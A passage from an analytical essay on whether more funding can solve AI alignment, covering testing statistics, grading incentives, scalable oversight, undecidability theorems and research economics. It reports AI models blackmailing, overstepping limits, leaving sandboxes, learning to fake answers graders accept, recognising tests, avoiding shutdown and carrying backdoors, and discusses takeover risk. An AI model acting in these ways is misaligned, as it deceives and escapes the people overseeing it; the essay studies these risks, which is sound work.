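According to the review, optimists say that an AI with a robust motive to be obedient or helpful can apply that motive in a wide variety of situations, while pessimists ask whether the AI has such a motive in the first place. In the example of the shops, an AI that wants them to be profitable will become more useful as it gets cleverer, even when it does the bookkeeping, while one that wants good figures will become more dangerous. Optimists and pessimists could agree about that and still disagree about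 which AI the training has produced.

The record so far doesn't settle the disagreement between Pope and Soares. Anthropic's fix for blackmail and similar acts kept working from one model to the next, as Pope would expect, but it didn't stop later models from overstepping their limits to finish a task. Soares predicts the worst trouble only after the sharp left turn, so earlier successes are only weak evidence against his view. He admits this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might models that pass some threshold of ability without the turn. His argument describes a serious possibility, but there is little evidence so far that it will happen.

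### One success against no failures

A model that proves an open theorem once has shown that it can do research mathematics, even if its other 99 attempts were nonsense. A model that behaves well once has shown very little. This difference leads to an argument about evidence:

1. One success is enough to show that a system can do something.
2. Showing that a system is aligned means showing that serious failures are absent, even when somebody provokes them or the system could gain by them.
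3. Tests that find no failures only limit how common failures can be in situations like the ones tested.
4. The worst harm may come from rare or unfamiliar situations.
5. Therefore alignment takes far more evidence to establish than capability.

The limit in the third premise is easy to calculate. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of all situations, and researchers test it in *n* situations picked independently and at random. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% confident, the researchers look for the failure rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

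*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

For small failure rates, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 situations. The next table applies this to an assistant that does a billion tasks a year.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a year that this still allows |
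|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These figures are a best case, because they assume that the model passes every test and that the tests are independent. If the model fails one of the 3,000 tests, the limit rises to about 1 in 630, and the researchers would need more than 4,700 tests in total, with no further failure, to get back to 1 in 1,000. If the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios with the names and dates changed, and the model does the same thing in every version of a scenario, the researchers have only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 1 in 10.

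Unfamiliar situations are a bigger problem. Suppose that 1% of the situations the assistant meets in real use resemble nothing in the tests. It might fail in all of them, so its overall failure rate could be a little over 1%, and three billion more tests of familiar situations would barely change that. A model that recognises tests creates the same problem, because every test then differs from real use in a way that could change the model's behaviour.

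*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* says that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose AI is safe overall, because people can use it in practically unlimited ways. The paper adds that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, so even a pass could be a sign of deception.

### How other engineers meet the burden

Aircraft makers face a similar burden. *Epistemic Norms* notes that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the arithmetic above, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without an accident, or 34 years of nonstop flying by a fleet of 10,000 aircraft.

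Engineers can establish that a system is very reliable with less testing by combining parts. Suppose an aircraft has three separate control systems, any one of which can fly it, and each fails in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Because the engineers understand how the systems fit together, they can check each one separately with about 3,000 hours of testing.

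AI companies can do something similar with a well-trained model, a second model that monitors it, and a sandbox that contains it. None of these has to be nearly perfect if their failures are independent. This is a strong reply to the argument about evidence, because companies would need only a manageable number of tests and some understanding of the design, instead of an impossible number of tests.

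But the calculation assumes that the three control systems fail independently. If a single fault, such as a fire, disables all three once in 100,000 hours, the aircraft is 10,000 times less safe than calculated. AI monitors may share faults with the models they watch, because companies train both on similar data. Unlike a metal wing, an AI model may also behave better when it is being inspected. The paper counts this as the main problem that alignment adds to ordinary safety engineering. It uses the aviation target only as an analogy, because alignment has no accident statistics or well-defined list of failures, and AI systems keep changing.

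The paper treats medicine as a better model. Clinical trials can't cover every kind of patient, but strict standards for trials still make claims about drugs more reliable. Alignment research falls far short of even that standard. In a pilot study for the paper, the author checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, and only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. A sample of ten papers checked by one person can't establish much, but it suggests that the field has left some fairly ordinary work undone, as the priorities view predicts.

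Reliable competence is also hard to establish. A bank that wants an agent to pay the right supplier 999,999 times in a million needs about three million error-free tests of its competence, whatever its aims are. The main difference in difficulty is therefore between doing something once and doing it dependably. Alignment is harder to check because a misaligned system may have a reason to hide its failures, while a payment error caused by incompetence usually comes to light when the supplier complains.

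### When nobody can grade the work

The argument about oversight concerns what happens when AI systems do work that people can't judge:

1. Training a system to behave well requires somebody, or something, to tell good behaviour from bad.
2. People can do this reliably only for work they understand.
3. As systems surpass people, more of their work goes beyond that, and ratings begin to reward whatever looks good.
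4. Many capabilities need no such judgement, because a computer can check whether a program runs, a proof is valid or a game is won.
5. Therefore training will go on improving capabilities after it has stopped improving alignment.

*AGI Ruin* gives two reasons for the third premise. An AI can earn a high rating by doing what people want or by deceiving them, so a rating is never a perfect measure of alignment. People also make predictable mistakes in their ratings, and an AI that learns to predict the ratings will learn those mistakes too.

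Poor grading can be worse than useless. Suppose a model can't solve some of its tasks. It gets 0 points for admitting this, 1 point for a fake solution that the graders accept, and −2 points for a fake that they catch.

| Share of fakes that graders catch | Average score for faking | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.7 | Admitting failure |
| 50% | −0.5 | Admitting failure |
| 33% | About 0 | Neither |
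| 20% | +0.4 | Faking |

Once the graders catch fewer than a third of the fakes, every further round of training makes the model more dishonest. The developer could raise the penalty to 20 points, so that faking would gain points on average only if graders caught fewer than about 1 in 21 fakes. But if the graders mistook 5% of correct solutions for fakes, a correct solution would earn slightly less than 0 on average, and the model would score highest by never attempting a solution.

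Kenton and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model to satisfy a weaker judge without a critic. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

In 2025, Hubinger based his case for worry mainly on this loss of reliable grading. He thought the misbehaviour seen so far had been easy to detect, because models wrote their bad intentions in their working notes, behaved badly in obvious ways, and did so again when researchers recreated similar situations. He expected more capable models to hide their intentions and behaviour better, and newer models' growing control over their notes makes that more plausible.

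Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. The score is the money earned, which a computer can count. But acquiring resources, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown all help a business make money, so training could strengthen these behaviors without anybody having asked for them. He thinks each of his scenarios has less than a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. In one of them, the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, produces a coherent misaligned system by itself. He has lowered his estimate of the chance of that happening from 5% to 10% down to 1% to 5%.

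### Whether weaker judges can keep up

The main reply is scalable oversight. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and people may be able to check much harder answers if an AI points out where to look. In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model was less accurate with a weak judge than with the answer key, and the critic recovered about 45% of the lost accuracy.

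That is encouraging, but in the other debate study, human judges improved and were still wrong 42% of the time, and AI judges did not reliably improve.

Garriga-Alonso puts more weight on an experiment in which non-experts, helped by AI models with some expert knowledge, successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model. The result supports his hope that aligned models can help people check the models that come after them. Other researchers replied that people and today's AI models are good at different things, so a team of both naturally does better than either. Once AI is better at everything, people may have little to add. The assistant models in the experiment may also have learned from experts' answers, which won't exist for work beyond any expert's ability.

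Another, less technical reply is that people can't train a model to write good research plans if they can't tell which of two plans is better. Anthropic's trouble with fuzzy tasks held back capability as well as oversight. So how easily training improves a model's work depends on whether that work can be checked, and both capability and alignment include some work that can be checked and some that can't. For example, a computer can record whether a model left its sandbox, and Anthropic's models improved quickly on that measure.

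This weakens the argument considerably, but the argument still holds in the cases that matter most. It is easy to check whether an agent has broken into a computer system or made money, but much harder to check whether it has told its users everything they would want to know. A future system might be superhuman at hacking and business but honest only to the extent that people can spot its lies.

### What more funding would change

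More money would weaken the argument about evidence more than the others. If automated tests cost a dollar each, three billion would cost less than 0.5% of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend on equipment in 2026. Funders could also pay for the replications and outside audits that alignment papers lack. The tests would still miss the 1% of situations that resemble none of them, and there would still be models that recognise tests. But engineers have reduced such unknowns before by learning how their systems work.

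The argument about feedback would still be a reason to expect difficulty. More training examples of the same kind can't separate two aims that produce the same behaviour. Research might distinguish them by finding ways to read a model's aims from its internal activity, or by testing how well deliberately planted aims persist as a model gains abilities. Soares complains that hardly anyone works on the hard parts, so his argument supports spending money differently at least as much as it supports despair.

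More funding would weaken the argument about oversight least, because the obvious way to spend it, hiring more experts to review research, could make oversight worse. Adding reviewers reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it makes the panel more likely to repeat a mistake that most experts make. Suppose a flawed research plan is impressive enough to fool 60% of experts. A single expert would approve it 60% of the time, while a majority of 101 experts judging it separately would approve it about 98% of the time.

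Better methods could still help, and researchers can look for them now by having judges evaluate much stronger models on questions with a hidden answer key. The critic in the debate experiment recovered 45% of the loss. If methods in later experiments recover as much when the model is much further ahead of its judge, one of the best arguments for the structural view will no longer hold. If the share recovered falls towards zero as that lead grows, spending more on the same methods won't be enough.

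## What the mathematical limits show

Theorems rule out a method that could check every possible system, and they rule out writing down every human value on too small a budget. Some defenders of the structural view argue from these theorems that no amount of funding could produce a full solution to alignment. But the theorems don't show that developers can't build a system that is safe enough, and similar theorems about capabilities didn't stop capabilities from advancing.

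### Rice's theorem

The best-known of these limits is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It states that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether the program's behavior has a given non-trivial property, such as never deleting the user's files. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem applies to what a program does, however its code is written.

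Suppose a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the user's files if it finds one. To know whether this program is safe, a checker would have to know whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have been unable to answer since 1742.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the general proof, which uses the same trick. For any program, someone can build a second one that runs the first and then does something harmful. The second program does harm only if the first eventually stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

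Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They conclude that the alignment of an arbitrary AI model is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can determine for every model whether it is aligned.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, but it doesn't rule out checking one particular model, and a developer needs to check only the model it has trained. Anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its inputs and outputs also always stops, so in principle a checker could try every input. In practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, the number of possible 1,000-fragment inputs has 4,699 digits. This is a practical obstacle, though, and a clever method might avoid most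 of the computation.

The limit applies more directly to AI agents, which combine a fixed language model with a general computer. The preprint *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that this combination makes safety undecidable again. No algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program that does the same thing as a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable, but every known general method may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. These results cover such agents as a class, so they don't rule out checking a particular agent, especially one designed to be easy to check.

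### The cost of checking

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that even where checking is possible, it would take too long. The paper is a preprint, and a computer check of its main theorems was unfinished when it came out. Yao defines a *policy* as a rule that turns each input into an output, and *alignment error* as the share of inputs on which the policy acts unsafely. The argument assumes that advanced systems are flexible enough to fit any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs. It also assumes that a system is safe only if no possible input leads it to cause a catastrophe, and that society tolerates less error as systems become more powerful.

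The central theorem is that checking whether the alignment error is exactly zero is *coNP-complete*. For such problems, one counterexample is enough to show quickly that the answer is no, but nobody knows a fast method that always confirms a yes. Yao's proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true for every combination of true and false values of its variables. Ten variables give 1,024 combinations. With 100 variables, a computer checking a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

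Real safety standards allow some failures, so Yao extends the result to error rates above zero. But the extension holds only if the tolerated error is smaller than the lowest error rate the policy could have without being perfect. If a policy has 10 yes-or-no inputs and every combination is equally likely, one bad combination already makes the error 1 in 1,024. Yao claims that a tolerance of 1 in a billion, similar to the target in aviation, falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The condition implies the opposite:

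| Yes-or-no inputs | Lowest error rate above zero | Does the theorem cover a tolerance of 1 in a billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | Yes |
| 20 | About 1 in 1 million | Yes |
| 30 | About 1 in 1.07 billion | No |
| 100 | About 1 in 10³⁰ | No |

The theorem applies only in the rows where a computer could try every input. The last row has too many inputs for that, but a developer could still run the three billion random tests that its tolerance requires. A larger budget could pay for them, though the tests would have to resemble real use.

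Yao also claims that safe networks have "measure zero", which means that a network picked at random would have no chance of being safe. The proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe networks being infinitely thin, but an infinitely thin boundary can still have a large region of safe networks on one side. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random and very simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard rate below 1%. Safe policies were rare in that simulation, but developers train networks rather than picking them at random.

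### Agreeing on many values

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2026), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on what is good. He circulated a first version in February 2025, and the AAAI conference published a peer-reviewed one the next year. Nayebi imagines *N* agents, some human and some artificial, with *M* objectives to discuss. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state of the world and update them as they exchange messages. They count as aligned when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores very probably differ by no more than a small amount *ε*.

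Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communication requires at least on the order of this many bits:

*M × N² × log(1/ε)*

This holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The next table uses base-2 logarithms and omits the constant factor, which the theorem does not specify.

| Objectives | Agents | Tolerated difference | Bits |
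|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1/16 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 1/256 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 1/16 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 5 | 1/16 | 100 million |

Greater precision requires few extra bits, while more agents and more objectives require many. But even 100 million bits is only about 12 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. The number of bits becomes unmanageable when there are vast numbers of objectives. Having a separate objective for every state of a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts would require about 10³⁰ objectives. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode "all human values" and that people should settle on a short list.

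Nayebi also studies agents with limited computing power, which learn about the world by sampling it. In the worst case, the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of possible states, because a dangerous state may be so rare that they almost never see it. He therefore calls reward hacking "globally inevitable" in large worlds. In his example of two such agents with a single objective, the upper limit on the number of steps for one particular procedure far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. A better procedure might need far fewer steps. He also proves that agents in his model can always reach agreement eventually.

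Nayebi describes his model as a best case because real agents are less rational than his and communicate less clearly. But the theorem covers the worst case for objectives, since it only shows that some very awkward ones exist. Human values have more structure than those objectives. For example, someone who wants honest advice about a café probably wants honest advice about a bakery too, so they don't have to communicate the second wish separately.

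The model also leaves out the problem that worries Soares most, which is that a real AI could understand what people want and still pursue something else. In the model, agents are aligned once they agree on how good each outcome would be.

### A survey of the limits

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a November 2026 preprint, is a position paper with no theorems of its own. It uses mathematical limits mainly to support its claim that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, even when the target is well defined.

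Großmann supports this claim with results about checking, monitoring and training AI systems, including Yao's. Katz and colleagues (2017) showed that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Ball and colleagues (2026) constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

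Großmann acknowledges that the results on checking cover general worst cases and do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to check. His "not solvable" therefore means that no general guarantee is available. This claim is much weaker than the title suggests, and many supporters of alignment research could accept it.

His argument that even aligned systems could harm society also has a mathematical counterpart. Franco and Gershenson prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one office assistant might be able to read customers' records and another to send email. Neither could leak the records alone, but together they could if they were able to communicate. A funder who pays only for tests of single agents would miss this risk.

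### Worst cases and the systems people build

These results mostly concern the hardest cases in a very large class, and the systems people actually build may be much easier. Despite the hardness result, Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, an algorithm for checking neural networks, and Yao acknowledges that it has shown promise on specific, bounded problems.

The same kinds of limits apply to capabilities. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but programmers write sorting programs all the time and can prove that particular ones work. Learning is also hard in the worst case. Yao cites a proof that learning even a rule of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)" is NP-hard, but developers have trained enormous networks. Nayebi's theorem allows an objective to be any quantity scored between 0 and 1, so it applies equally to a million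 factual questions on which an AI has to agree with experts. Language models have still learned a great deal of what experts know.

Defenders of the structural view reply that an AI can be capable by succeeding on average, but to be safe it must avoid catastrophe even in the worst case. A model can fail on the hardest 1% of maths problems and still be very useful, but not if it causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks. Yao adds that a powerful AI with bad aims will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so average results would be misleading. Even with a failure rate of 1 in a billion, an AI that made 1,000 decisions a second would fail about once every 11.6 days. Großmann argues that failures could also spread if AI systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that drift from their intended behaviour.

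This is a good reason to hold safety to a higher standard, but it mixes up two kinds of worst case. Safety requires the system people have built to behave well on its worst input, whereas the theorems about checking mostly concern the worst system anyone could build. Similarly, an aircraft has to survive the worst storm it may meet, but its engineers don't need a method for checking every conceivable aircraft.

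The reply is stronger when someone may have deliberately made the system hard to check. Yao describes a policy with a hidden *backdoor* that makes it misbehave only when the input contains a secret key. Finding the trigger without the key would be as hard as breaking the encryption that protects it. A hacker could plant such a backdoor, and so could a misaligned AI that helps train its successor, which is one of Hubinger's fears. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce one. The limits on checking are therefore most worrying for a company that builds new models with the help of models it doesn't trust.

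None of these theorems measures how much progress depends on spending, so none shows that extra spending would bring little progress. The priorities view requires only enough alignment for the work people give to AI, not perfection. Yao argues that the tolerated error approaches zero as capability grows without limit, but it is still above zero at any particular level of capability.

### What to stop funding and what to keep

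Given the sound results, funders should give up on a universal checker for arbitrary AI systems, a complete specification of human values, and tests that cover every possible situation equally well. Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the situations where failure would do the most damage, which would make better use of a safety budget of any size.

Designing systems to be checkable remains a reasonable aim. Melo and colleagues conclude from Rice's theorem that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of trying to add it to an arbitrary model afterwards. Even Yao, who calls safe machine learning logically impossible, says the remaining options include limiting a system's abilities and designing it to be safe by construction.

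Suppose the bank's assistant can move money only through a short program that allows payments to approved suppliers, up to £10,000 a day. Engineers could prove that the program enforces these limits without understanding the assistant. Whatever the assistant's aims, the bank could lose at most £10,000 a day through the program. The guarantee fails if the assistant can move money another way, and Franco and Gershenson warn that such lists of permitted actions generally give imperfect protection when an agent can use a general-purpose computer. The design also has an alignment tax, because the assistant can't pay a new supplier in an emergency.

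A more ambitious approach is to build in a few simple values. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes an agent with five goals, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing its task well. He weights the goals so that no success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. He proves that, in a simplified game, an agent that maximised these goals would let people correct it or shut it down. If training instils the goals only approximately, the chance of a violation stays within a limit that depends on the size of the errors.

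Nayebi also proves that nobody can always tell whether an arbitrary agent modified by hackers will remain correctable forever. However, an auditor can efficiently check whether it will remain correctable over a limited number of steps, and could repeat the check regularly. A funder who asks for this weaker guarantee can therefore get one that auditors can check.

The difficulty is getting a trained network to have those five goals. Nayebi calls this remaining step an "ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization" (ML is machine learning). But proponents of the structural view expect trouble at this step, because training can reward only the behaviour that people see. The proof gives developers a target, but they still have to find out whether their training achieves it.

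*Guaranteed Safe AI*, a research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a precise safety requirement, and a program that verifies whether an AI's actions satisfy it. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. A model for the bank's payments might need to cover little more than accounts, suppliers and limits, but a model for an AI that advises a government would have to cover how a whole society reacts, which nobody knows how to write down. Money for such guarantees is therefore likely to achieve the most in narrow, well-understood settings.

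Großmann would put resources into reducing the harm AI does now and helping institutions withstand failures, without waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come. For example, he would want developers and officials to be ready to respond together if AI agents flooded a public office with applications. This work is worth funding whether or not alignment has a general solution, but that doesn't justify abandoning alignment research, which Großmann still regards as an important way to control risk.

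## How progress responds to money, people and time

Even if a safe enough system is mathematically possible, the priorities view still depends on its fourth premise, that extra resources would bring enough progress in time. Nobody has measured how much progress extra resources bring in alignment. In other fields, large increases in effort have usually brought much smaller increases in progress. Some steps also can't begin until others have finished, so a few extra years may help more than a much larger budget.

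### A simple model of research

Economists who study innovation often describe research with a formula like this one:

*rate of progress = c × effort^λ*

Effort means researchers together with the money and computing power they use. The constant *c* represents how easy it is to make progress on the problem with current ideas and tools. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity. If λ is 1, ten equally good teams achieve ten times as much as one. λ is below 1 if teams duplicate one another's work, if coordination takes up their time, or if the field hired its best people first.

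| λ | Rate of progress with ten times the effort | Effort needed for five times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | About 3.2 times | 25 times |
| 0.3 | About 2 times | About 214 times |

These values of λ are only illustrations, but they lead to very different plans. Starting from the 300 alignment researchers in the 2023 estimate, making progress five times as fast would take 1,500, 7,500 or about 64,000 people, depending on λ. A few large grants could pay for 1,500. Universities couldn't train 64,000 in a few years, although the money exists. At a hypothetical $500,000 each per year, they would cost $32 billion a year, less than 5% of what four technology companies planned to spend on equipment in 2026.

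The formula also leaves out what researchers have already discovered. Suppose a team has ten problems to solve and the first takes a year. All ten take about four and a half years if each solution makes the next problem 20% quicker to solve, but 26 years if each problem takes 20% longer than the one before.

A reliable way to read a model's aims would help with almost every other problem in alignment, so money that produced one early would also speed up later research. But good alignment tests become less useful as models learn to recognise them, and a constant budget then buys less progress each year.

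### Chips and the rising cost of ideas

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) measured this in several industries. In its best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, the paper found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

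Duplicated work could explain part of the chip result. If λ were 0.5, 18 times the effort would have produced only about 4.2 times the progress, and problems becoming about 4.2 times harder would have to explain the rest. Better coordination might recover some of the loss from duplication, but it wouldn't make the problems easier.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to raise alignment funding once and then hold it steady. It is more favorable to the wider priorities view, since chips kept improving for as long as the industry kept hiring. Customers paid for that because they wanted faster computers. They pay for alignment work in a similar way only when it addresses failures they notice.

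The result depends on measuring progress in doublings. If we counted the transistors added each year instead, research would appear to be speeding up enormously. Measuring in multiples seems right for alignment too, since each tenfold cut in a model's failure rate takes about ten times as many tests to confirm.

### Apollo, cancer and computer security

President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969. The programme cost about $25 billion in the money of the time and employed some 400,000 people at its peak. Engineers could already plot a course using Newton's laws, rockets had just carried the first people into space, and anyone could see whether a landing had succeeded. NASA still had much to work out, including how two spacecraft could meet in orbit, but it could divide the job into thousands of parts and test most of them separately. When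 a fire in a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA redesigned the capsule and flew a crew in it the following year.

Some alignment problems resemble the Moon landing. Anthropic had a clear goal of stopping models from leaving their sandboxes, could count how often they left, and quickly reduced the number. But engineers have no equivalent of Newton's laws for predicting how a much more capable model will behave. The standard for alignment also rises with every new model, whereas the Moon stayed at practically the same distance while engineers worked to reach it.

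The American "war on cancer" began with less knowledge. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, biologists had not yet discovered that damage to the body's own genes drives the disease, but some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted death rate kept rising for about 20 years. It has since fallen by about a third, according to the American Cancer Society, and much of that fall came from people giving up smoking.

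Money did help some patients a lot. In the 1960s, most children with the most common childhood leukaemia died of it, but about nine in ten now survive. Another leukaemia shows how long a chain of discoveries can take. Researchers noticed an abnormal chromosome in patients' cells in 1960, spent the next decades working out which gene and protein it affected, and had an approved drug against that protein in 2001.

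Like cancer research in 1971, alignment research covers many problems under one name, and their basic mechanisms are poorly understood. Researchers can't yet say in general how training produces a model's aims. Timing matters more for alignment, though, because a cancer drug that arrives 20 years late can still save people who fall ill afterwards, but an alignment method can't help if it arrives after an irreversible failure.

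Computer security remains an unsolved problem, although defenders knew a great deal about it from the start. James P. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force described how a program that fails to check memory addresses can let an intruder take control, and attackers still exploit such errors. The research firm Gartner expected organisations to spend about $213 billion on information security in 2025. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic found thousands of flaws in its own systems.

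In security, attackers adapt to new defenses, so defenders can make steady progress without becoming any safer. Alignment researchers already face this problem with people who write jailbreaks, and would face a worse form of it with a model that wanted to deceive its testers. But security also has lasting successes, such as modern encryption, which defenders designed so that they could study its strength mathematically. And unlike security engineers, AI developers train the possible opponent themselves, so the model would not be an opponent if they succeeded in giving it good aims.

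Three cases with such different outcomes are not enough to estimate an average value of λ, but they suggest that a large budget works best when people already understand the mechanism and can recognise success. For alignment, that favours funding research into basic understanding early, before attempting anything like an Apollo programme.

### Work that has to happen in order

Even plentiful money and good ideas can't shorten some waits. Suppose a research project would take one team ten years, and 40% of the work has to happen in sequence. With *n* times as many people, it takes:

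*4 years + 6 years ÷ n*

Doubling the staff cuts the project to 7 years, and ten times the staff cuts it to 4.6. With a thousand times the staff, it still takes slightly more than 4 years, so adding staff can never make the project more than 2.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and apply it to splitting a calculation among many processors. If a dangerous system will exist in three years, the project can't finish in time on any budget.

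Soares thinks that alignment needs more serial time than capability research, and that this changes which projects are worth funding. In his toy model from *A note about differential technological development*, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. They can just finish if AGI is 26 years away, but they fail if it arrives two years sooner, even if they have completed all 900 years of divisible work.

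This is a more severe version of the worry about safety research that also raises capabilities. A project could complete most of the world's alignment research and still do harm by bringing the deadline forward. Soares says that real research is more complicated than his model, and the 25 years are an assumption. If the pieces took five years each, losing two of the 26 years would hardly matter.

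According to Soares, alignment contains such long pieces of work because one person has to think through some of the theory over several years. The forum thread *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* gives his two examples, Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

Einstein and Grothendieck were less isolated than these examples suggest. Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years, but he needed the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to show him the right geometry, and by the end David Hilbert was working on the same equations. Grothendieck had a large seminar and a colleague, Jean Dieudonné, who helped him write up the results. The examples show that deep theory can take most of a decade, but not that extra people are useless or that alignment depends on such a theory.

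Extra people can also help without working together. Soares has argued that skilled newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research directions, so four times as many of them won't finish the work in a quarter of the time. But suppose each direction has an independent 2% chance of being the right one. The chance that at least one team is pursuing a right direction is then 18% with ten teams, 64% with 50, and 87% with 100. Adding teams therefore makes success much more likely, even if the successful team still needs ten years.

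The evidence so far suggests that alignment research mixes work that can be done in parallel with work that must be done in sequence. Within months, work done mostly by one researcher nearly eliminated blackmail in Anthropic's tests, which suggests that problems with a clear score require little sequential work. Barak expects many rounds of experiments. If each round lasts two months, a solution that takes 30 rounds will take five years. More computing power lets a team try more variants in each round, which might reduce the number of rounds, but the team still has to see the results of one round before it can plan the next.

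### The first critical try

Serial time is a problem for safety mainly if the research has a deadline, and defenders of the structural view think it does. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people will have to get alignment right the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it went wrong.

People who expect gradual progress reply that developers will see many correctable failures first. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but he thinks earlier experiments and failures can teach people how to make it succeed. Less capable AI systems might also help with the research, or make takeover harder, and so postpone the critical moment.

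This reply applies only to problems that weaker systems also have. Suppose the first critical try would have a 40% chance of disaster if developers learned nothing beforehand. Problems shared with weaker systems account for 30 percentage points of that risk, and each correctable failure lets developers halve what remains of them. After five such failures, about 1 of the 30 points is left. The other 10 points come from problems that appear only in a system that could succeed in taking over, so the earlier failures don't reduce them and the total risk is still about 11%.

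People disagree about how large that last part is. The failures of summer 2026 revealed a tendency to overstep limits, and companies could train against it, as Christiano's view predicts. But none of the agents involved had a realistic chance of taking over, so nobody learned how a model behaves when it has one. Researchers can simulate such a chance, but a model that recognises the simulation may not behave as it would if the chance were real.

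The danger continues after the first critical try succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that catastrophic risks could arise at several stages of AI development, including long after the first AGI. If each of 50 successive systems had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. A large research effort before the first system would be worth much less if funding fell sharply afterwards.

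### One forecaster's estimates

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who thinks scalable oversight deserves more effort, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under different amounts of political will. His estimates indicate how much a serious effort might help.

In Plan A, countries cooperate closely, invest heavily in safety and take about ten years over the most dangerous stage. Greenblatt puts the risk at 7%. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months over its rivals. Plan D relies on a small team with limited computing power, inside a company that mostly doesn't share its concerns. Greenblatt adds a Plan E with almost no dedicated effort and puts its risk at 75%.

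These are one person's judgments, not backed by any experiment. If he is roughly right, people's choices matter enormously and the problem is far from hopeless. But even the best plan leaves a higher risk than anyone would accept from a power station.

The figures don't isolate the effect of money, because Plan A also differs from Plan E in time and international cooperation. Time alone could account for a lot of the difference. Plan A's ten years are 13 to 60 times as long as the lead in Plan C, so researchers working at the same pace would get that much more done on the same annual budget. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go towards making Plans C and D work, which puts much of the responsibility on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

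### Slowing capabilities

In the model, doubling the time produces more progress than doubling the effort whenever λ is below 1. Total progress is the rate multiplied by the number of years, so doubling the years doubles the progress. Doubling the effort multiplies it by 2^λ, or about 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

Suppose alignment needs 40 more units of progress, researchers currently make 5 a year, and a dangerous system will exist in four years. The table shows how long developers would have to delay that system if λ is 0.5.

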